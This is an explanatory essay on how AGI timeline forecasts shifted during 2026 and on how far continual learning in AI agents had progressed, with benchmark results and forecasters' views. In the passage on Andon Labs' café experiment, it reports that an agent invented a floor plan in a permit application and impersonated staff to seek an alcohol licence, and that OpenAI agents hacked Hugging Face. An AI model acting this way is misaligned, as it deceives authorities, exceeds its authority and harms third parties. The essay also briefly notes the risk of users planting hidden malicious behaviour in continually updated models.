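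Company data support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart or *AI 2027* imply, and that the gap is widening. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks that agents completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either predicts. He attributes the gap to the need for tasks that a program can score, which excludes most of the messiness of real work.

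Part of this slow growth may come from how people use the tools. Staff who trust an agent more will give it harder jobs, so its success rate at a given task length can stay flat even as the agent improves. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Neither measure is enough alone, since a company that wants to replace an employee needs the agent to do whatever work arrives.

### Running a shop

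Wiblin considers messy work the biggest uncertainty about AGI timelines, and in July 2026 it was his only reason for expecting a later date. A chief executive, for example, must decide what to pay attention to and may not know for months whether a decision was right. Such work provides little feedback for reinforcement learning that relies on checkable problems.

His first example shows how much the result depends on the form of the task. GDPval, an OpenAI test, consists of well-specified jobs from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People did the grading in 2025 and AI models did it in 2026, so the true gain may be smaller. GDPval also leaves out the work of defining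 the task, which is much of what an employee does.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a business in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Models finished with about $10,000 by July, up from about $1,000 a year earlier, but the test's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000. Models don't work out the winning strategy, which apparently involves negotiating supplier prices down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin goods such as family-size bags of crisps. Some newer models also earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so poor strategy explains only part of the gap.

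The AI Village gives models real projects and lets them work alone or together. The models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise, signed up 98 newsletter subscribers and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed human help to recover. The newer ones stayed on task but spent too much time planning.

Andon Labs went further and put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona hired two baristas, managed them through a messaging app, and arranged electricity and broadband. It also forgot to place some food orders before the deadline, bought 120 eggs although the café can't cook them, and made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating. The café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in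 two months. The San Francisco shop, run by an agent called Luna, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning.

These losses are weaker evidence than they look, since most new cafés that people open also close within a few years, and Andon Labs had no human manager running a similar café for comparison. The invented floor plan is stronger evidence, because an employer would dismiss someone for that kind of error, and spending more computing power on the same application might not catch it. Some agents also exceeded their authority. Mona impersonated Andon Labs staff to apply for an alcohol licence, and OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

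AA-Briefcase, which appeared as Wiblin was finishing his script, tests whether models can do a month of work in fields such as product management. They must sort through thousands of disorganised files and satisfy people who want different things. Fable 5 ranked first but completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

Whether 3% is low depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. A model with a 24-hour horizon and a constant hourly failure rate should complete under 1% of tasks that take 167 hours. But METR's curve for Opus 4.5 was much flatter, and with that slope the same model should complete about 25%. The score is therefore better than METR's tasks suggest if the failure rate is constant, but much worse if the flatter curve holds. Wiblin regrets that we can't yet test whether AI is improving faster on tidy work or on messy work, because dollars in a vending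 machine and hours of programming have no common unit.

Buyers, at least, found the agents useful. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May. The rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December, even though the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Patel's December argument from the companies' small revenue was now weaker, because revenue was growing much faster than he or almost anyone else had expected. It still had some force, because $47 billion is only about a quarter of 1% of the $20 trillion or more that knowledge workers earn.

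### Paperwork on a computer

In 2025, Patel and Douglas made forecasts about a narrower kind of messy work, tax returns and expense receipts. Patel had asked Douglas about the end of 2026.

The best OSWorld score of 2025 was 72.6%. An agent with that score would finish a job made up of five simple screen tasks like those in OSWorld about 20% of the time, if failures are independent. OSWorld does not penalize serious mistakes, such as entering an invented figure on a tax form, more than minor ones.

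Mona's record is a better guide to paperwork, because Mona dealt with real suppliers and authorities. It could find the right office, fill in an application and send it, which few people would have expected of an agent in early 2025. But filing a tax return with a made-up receipt is worse than filing late. AA-Briefcase tests how well agents sort disorganised files, as a tax return requires, and even Fable 5 rarely got everything right. By July 2026, then, agents could do each part of Patel's tax job some of the time, but nobody could safely leave the whole job to one. These tests don't cover expense claims, which are shorter and easier to check, so Douglas may still have been right about those.

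### Faster progress inside Anthropic

In July, Wiblin also tried to judge whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Claude Mythos, a very large model that Anthropic announced in April, had brought about six months of normal progress in three months. Its successor, two months later, had improved only at the old rate, even though Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos. Wiblin thought Mythos's size was the likelier explanation for the earlier jump. It was rumoured to have about five times as many weights as earlier Claude models, and a bigger model gives a one-time jump. He warned that he had only two data points and that the next release might change his view.

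METR had access to that next release and to other models that Anthropic had kept internal. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research, mostly to assist people, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

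If that is right, Wiblin's July reading needs revising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that anyone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Scaling and reinforcement learning may well explain how agents became useful in December 2025, but the faster progress after that seems to have come largely from the agents themselves.

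The report also supports Kokotajlo's argument to Patel that AI could speed up research before it learns on the job, because METR found a speed-up but no evidence that models had gained that ability. However, METR had not found an automated coder, and people still directed the work.

Several things limit how much the result should change a forecast. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put the plausible range for the true speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

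Even so, Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improving AI was further off. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The report found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though METR was not confident of this. Wiblin had thought a shortage of chips for experiments might be such a bottleneck, since a company that automated all its staff would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

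### Forecasts for automated coding

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts well before METR's report. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from December 2030 to around mid-2029, and Lifland's from January 2035 to around mid-2033. A few months of good results had reversed the previous autumn's changes and returned both AGI medians to roughly where they were in the summer of 2025.

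Two of the stated reasons concern the time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time matters more than the lower horizon requirement. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is about 13.7 doublings short of three working years, or 6,000 hours. At a constant rate, shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 21 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year saves another six. The team's own model has doublings speed up over time, so the changes save less time there, and Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months.

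The larger change was only partly a response to new events. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had continued the fast trend, but the team also cited METR's revised tasks, which produced a faster trend than the old ones, and its own reexamination of existing data. The growth of Claude Code, which reached annual revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, provided some support from outside the benchmarks.

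Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automated coder still differ by two years. When a reader asked why, the AI Futures Project replied that the biggest difference, apart from the model's settings, was "vibes". Kokotajlo extrapolates the progress of coding agents and arrives at 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer.

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it trusted them more. It had added two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers. The team prefers uplift because it is easier to say what value an automated coder would have than how long a horizon it would need. In the simple version, u − 1 grows exponentially, where u is the uplift, and the time until u reaches 20 is

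T = D × log₂(19 / (u₀ − 1)),

where u₀ is the uplift now and D the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. The other two rows below change them to values that the team discusses.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Time to an uplift of 20 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months | spring 2028 |
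| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | 9 months | spring 2027 |
| 1.04 (his rough lower bound, from METR's second developer study) | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |

With this method, the disagreement over how much AI helps programmers today changes the forecast by about three years. The team suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate that help, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, but argues that a constant bias would have little effect on the growth rate.

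All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that the world was moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

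The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. The team had been unclear about this before, so some of any difference from older forecasts may come from the clearer definition. Anyone who expects a pause would expect later dates than those published. Lifland adds some time to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. Brendan Halstead, the model's third author, lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

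### How far opinion outside the project moved

Wiblin estimated in July that his timeline had shortened by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. Five developments had shortened his timeline, including useful agents, revenue and the Mythos jump, and only the results on messy work had lengthened it. METR's chart did not change it, because he had already expected a doubling every four months. In January he had thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2029 or 2030, and by July he thought it was plausible in 2028. He still thought the mid-2030s were possible, partly because nobody knew how much training on checkable tasks helps with other work. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on AI for the US government, wrote in March that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon.

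Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system moved by about the same amount, from November 2033 to October 2032 by late July. That is still more than a year later than its median at the start of 2025.

A panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May kept a much later date. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession where AI falls short can delay it by years, even if agents write code well. In another 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

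## What became of continual learning by late 2026

The coding agents that led forecasters to shorten their AGI timelines in 2026 still started every session with the same weights. Developers had several ways to help them retain what they learned. Between June and November, at least five groups published tests of whether agents improve over a series of related tasks.

### Ways to give a released model a lasting memory

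The simplest way to retain what a model learns is to leave everything in its context. The model then has every instruction, attempt and correction word for word until the context is full. Because a longer context takes more memory to store, agents such as Claude Code condense long sessions into summaries, which leave out details that may matter later.

An agent can also record what it learned in a file at the end of a task, and the harness (the software around the model) adds the file to the context in the next session. A skill file describes how to do a particular job, such as preparing a monthly report. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), an agent works through 100 related subtasks and can add or rewrite skill files after each one. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares agents that keep the full record of two practice tasks with agents that write a short summary of them. Files take up almost no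 storage, but they contain only what the model picked out and could put into words, and the model has to reread them every time.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* estimates how long an agent could keep working from accumulated notes. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens, uses half of it for each task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task. The other half has room for notes on 500 tasks, so at ten tasks a day it fills up after 50 days. By then the agent reads half a million tokens of notes before it starts each task. The harness could load only the notes that look relevant, which removes this limit but may leave out a note the agent needs.

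Repeated fine-tuning stores experience in the weights. A developer collects records of the model's work and people's corrections, turns them into training examples, trains the model further and releases the new version if it does better. The model can pick up habits that nobody could write down, and it doesn't have to read anything to use them. It loses the details of single events, and the training can damage older abilities. The developer also pays for the training, scoring and checks each time.

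Baseten (2026), a company that hosts AI models for businesses, called continual learning "essentially solved" for specialised tasks, because a company can retrain its model whenever its data change. It meant tasks with a fixed form, such as extracting data from documents. Start-ups sell this kind of retraining as a service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person company that investors valued at $300 million, retrains open models on feedback from a customer's staff. PhAI Labs (2026) released a research assistant for biologists that learns in two alternating loops. In one, the weights stay fixed while another model proposes small changes to the harness, and the system keeps only those that improve results on test tasks. In the other, the harness stays fixed while reinforcement learning updates the weights. PhAI Labs tried this on a small open model for three cycles, each with ten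 rounds of harness changes and 20 weight updates.

A large AI company could do something similar for everyone at once. Anthropic, for example, might collect successful Claude Code sessions and train each month's model on them. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but argues that it is not continual learning. A shared model would mostly learn what many users have in common, but the biologist in Patel's December essay needs a model that learns how her own laboratory prepares slides.

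Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is running. As the model reads a document, it predicts each next token and uses its errors to adjust weights reserved for this purpose, much as in pretraining. These weights take up the same space however much the model reads, but they keep only a compressed trace of the text, and updating them takes extra computation. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that this contributes to continual learning only if the useful changes carry over into later sessions.

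Google researchers proposed a related design, Nested Learning, in 2025. It divides a model into parts that update constantly to take in new information and parts that update rarely to protect older knowledge. The brain may do something comparable. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a language model to the neocortex, which changes gradually, and argues that the model has no equivalent of the hippocampus, which lets people take in new information without overwriting the old.

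Giving each customer different weights is expensive because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and it can share that work only among conversations that use the same weights. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) estimates that chips running DeepSeek V3, a large open model, work efficiently only with more than 2,400 conversations at once. A small firm with 24 conversations running on its own version would have about 1% of that number, and a single user might need over 100 times as much computing power per token.

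A cheaper option is to share the main weights among customers and give each one a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights holds about 67 million numbers. The adapter adds to it the product of two smaller tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Patel's cost estimate applies only if an adapter is too small to hold what a model learns at a company.

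Frozen weights are also safer. Transformer notes that if a model updated after every conversation, users could easily train it to be racist. Patel adds that a user might plant a hidden malicious behaviour that spreads to other customers, and that he knows of little research on keeping a constantly changing model well behaved.

### What agents gained from their earlier tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested each agent on the same problems with and without its history. In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the test renames tables and changes formats,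 so the agent also has to discard outdated information.

The main measure is how much of the possible improvement the agent's history provides:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

The best result was a gain of about 25%, equivalent to an agent scoring 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it.

| What the agent keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
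|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History with automatic summaries (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Extracted memories, ten most relevant loaded (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
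| Notes that the model rewrites as it works | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results only partly support this, because Mem0 did as well as the whole history at the same cost, and many margins of error are several points wide. Notes did much worse with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 4.6, so the value of a notes file depends heavily on the model that writes it.

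History helped most in sales forecasting, where the best agent's scores rose by the third problem and stayed up. It made hardly any difference in poker, disease studies and work on a software project. The agents often stuck to an early wrong conclusion even after feedback contradicted it. The lack of improvement in the software project is striking because new engineers spend much of their first months getting to know a company's code.

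The *Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one job. In one task, a chip engineer reviews which bug fixes affect the company's processor, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it keeps its files and notes throughout, and it has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42% of the assignments when allowed one submission for each. When it got feedback and a second try after a failure, it passed 48% and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

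A submission passes a level only if it meets every requirement on that level's checklist, which has about 27 on average. An agent that met each requirement 97% of the time, independently, would pass a level with 27 requirements about 44% of the time. Low scores here may therefore have as much to do with reliability as with learning.

The Exam doesn't yet measure how much an agent learns from one task to the next. One of its two runs adds feedback and an extra try, which raised the median system's score by 5.3 points, but according to the paper, measuring learning would need a separate run with the memory reset before each task. The pass rates by level don't settle the question either. In the run with feedback, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth levels it reached. Experience may have helped it with later levels, but those also have longer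 checklists, and it reached them only on tasks it found easier.

The harness, the software around a model, made a larger difference than the feedback. The same six models passed an average of 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that some of Patel's trouble with his tools came from how he used them, and this gap shows how much the choice of harness can also matter.

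*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on machine-learning research. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. One copy of the agent kept its conversation and files through a series of three to five related problems, while another started each problem from scratch.

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they scored on average 24 points out of 100 higher with their history than without it. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five still scored higher with their history. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached its first working solution about nine minutes earlier with its history, but Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with it. Notes that an agent had written on related problems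 changed where it started and what it tried, but didn't reliably improve the result.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for some agents. Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they ran GPT-5.6 Sol's comparison three times, its gain on the main measure of speed averaged 6.1 points but varied by up to 7.1. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are much harder to attribute to chance.

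None of these results shows human-like improvement over weeks of work. The streams in the research test last two and a half hours at most, and *Continual Learning Bench* uses tens of problems in a row. Opus 5 spent about 59 hours on the Exam's run with feedback, longer than a working week, but without the memory reset needed to show what it learned. No results are reported for people working through the same sequence, so nobody knows how large a human-like gain would be. All three tests also left the models' weights fixed. Asawa and colleagues say they have not yet tried test-time training, so the methods closest to what Patel has in mind remain untested on these problems.

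### Patel's prediction a year later

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. By early December 2026, the nearest matches were the start-ups' retraining services. A news search found no release under that name from a leading AI company, though it could easily have missed one. The *Continual Learning Exam* treats the memory and skill files in Claude Cowork and Codex as a basic level of continual learning, so the prediction came true if those count. Patel doesn't count them, since in August he dismissed notes kept between sessions.

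He had also expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. That forecast can't be judged before 2030, but the 2026 test results fit it. They fit an earlier date almost as well. Someone who expected human-level continual learning in 2028 would not have been surprised that agents captured a quarter of the possible improvement in 2026.

The results are harder to reconcile with a forecast by Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who said on the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026" (*Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, 2026). He may have meant something less than a human's ability to learn a job, and a programmer might be satisfied with an agent that keeps good notes. But the agents in these tests often failed to use what they had seen a few problems earlier, and in November METR found no sign that Anthropic's internal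 models did better.

In August 2026, Patel still treated continual learning as a future development and gave no date for it. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* changes his saxophone analogy so that each student writes notes for the next, as agents now do for their later sessions. He still thinks the experience eventually has to go into the student's brain.

His view of what would follow progress on continual learning had changed more than his view of the obstacle. In December he didn't expect the first company to make progress to gain a runaway lead, because others would imitate it and the gains from deploying more copies would eventually shrink. He thought each of the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. In August he expected the leader's advantage to grow. The best model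 would get the most difficult work, learn the most from it and improve further, and a customer who switched to another company would lose an assistant with months of experience. He didn't explain why the diminishing returns he described in December would no longer limit that advantage.

### Whether the gap still matters

Some people think AI companies can work around the gap. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to manage their own notes well, without changing any weights after release. It distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent. Notes and documentation supply the information, and each new model brings more intelligence.

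The test by Qin and colleagues gives this view some support. An agent that started from nothing caught up within half an hour with a copy that had memory, because it could work out again what the copy remembered. Where the facts are in the code or the data, a strong model can recover them with little effort, and memory mainly saves time. This may be why coding agents became so useful without learning on the job. Recovering facts this way is less likely to work for a client's unwritten preferences, because a new session has nothing to recover them from.

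Larger models don't seem to use experience better just because they are larger. On *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its history than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% against 25.4%), at a higher cost. The margins of error, about four points on each figure, overlap, so Opus may not be worse at this. But when the work can't be rediscovered, the workaround depends on larger models being better at this, and there is no sign here that they are.

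Companies outside software still complain about the gap, and some of them sell a remedy. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose small models learn how an organisation works and add that knowledge to each prompt before it reaches a large model. It compares models to new employees who need repeated guidance, and cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made them more productive but only 37%, about the same share as a year earlier, said it had added anything to their company's earnings. Missing knowledge could help explain that difference, but so could slow reorganisation and the cost of checking AI's work, and the survey doesn't separate these causes. Mark Girolami, the start-up's chief scientist, has a commercial interest in the explanation he gives, which blames the way companies design and deploy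 these systems more than the models' architecture.

Others think a solution is close. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model's weights and context as two unconnected superhuman memories, and argues that methods for updating weights may be nearer than most people assume. If these methods scale and no other large obstacle appears, AGI could come sooner than expected. Richard Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", though he thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence.

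Preventing forgetting might not be enough. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers spent years on the wrong problems and that people still learn better than models. A model that never forgot anything could still need thousands of examples to learn a new client's habits.

### Learning to learn by imitation

Steven Byrnes has a more basic objection to the hope that language models will learn continually. Pretraining trains a model to imitate what people wrote. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes says that even a good imitation of people would not gain their ability to learn.

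In 2023 Byrnes had described how working on a new lidar sensor gave him concepts he did not have at the start. To predict what an engineer will write after months of such work from only her first week of writing, a model would have to develop the concepts she develops, which means doing the learning itself. Byrnes accepts that an imaginary computer with unlimited power could do this by simulating her. He thinks a real network cannot compute anything close to the right process, however long its context.

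One reply is that language models no longer learn only by imitation, and that rewarding success across many sessions might eventually produce the ability to learn continually, as Patel had suggested to Karpathy. But such training would be very expensive, and developers lack open-ended tasks whose scoring a model can't cheat. The *Continual Learning Exam* offers tasks for this purpose. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested testing the approach by training models on different numbers of practice environments and seeing whether those trained on more pick up new tasks faster after release.

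Another reply is to add a training loop, so that the system regularly trains itself on records of its own work. Byrnes answers that the learning would then come from the loop and not from imitation. He believes that no modification of this kind will give language models real continual learning, but he doesn't argue that in the post. The post therefore doesn't rule out that a company could turn a pretrained model into a continual learner by adding something other than imitation.

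One reader replied that he had long agreed that a model's context is no substitute for changing its weights, but that relying on this belief had made his predictions worse. He now leaned weakly towards thinking that small changes, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI. He compares AI designs to a family tree, in which a new kind of system may share a recent ancestor with current models and need only a small change. His list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind current language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. These came seven, five and two years apart.

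The shrinking gaps make it plausible that the next landmark will come soon, and AGI could arrive within a few years even if Byrnes is right about imitation. But the list includes only problems that researchers solved. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and companies were still releasing models with frozen weights 37 years later.
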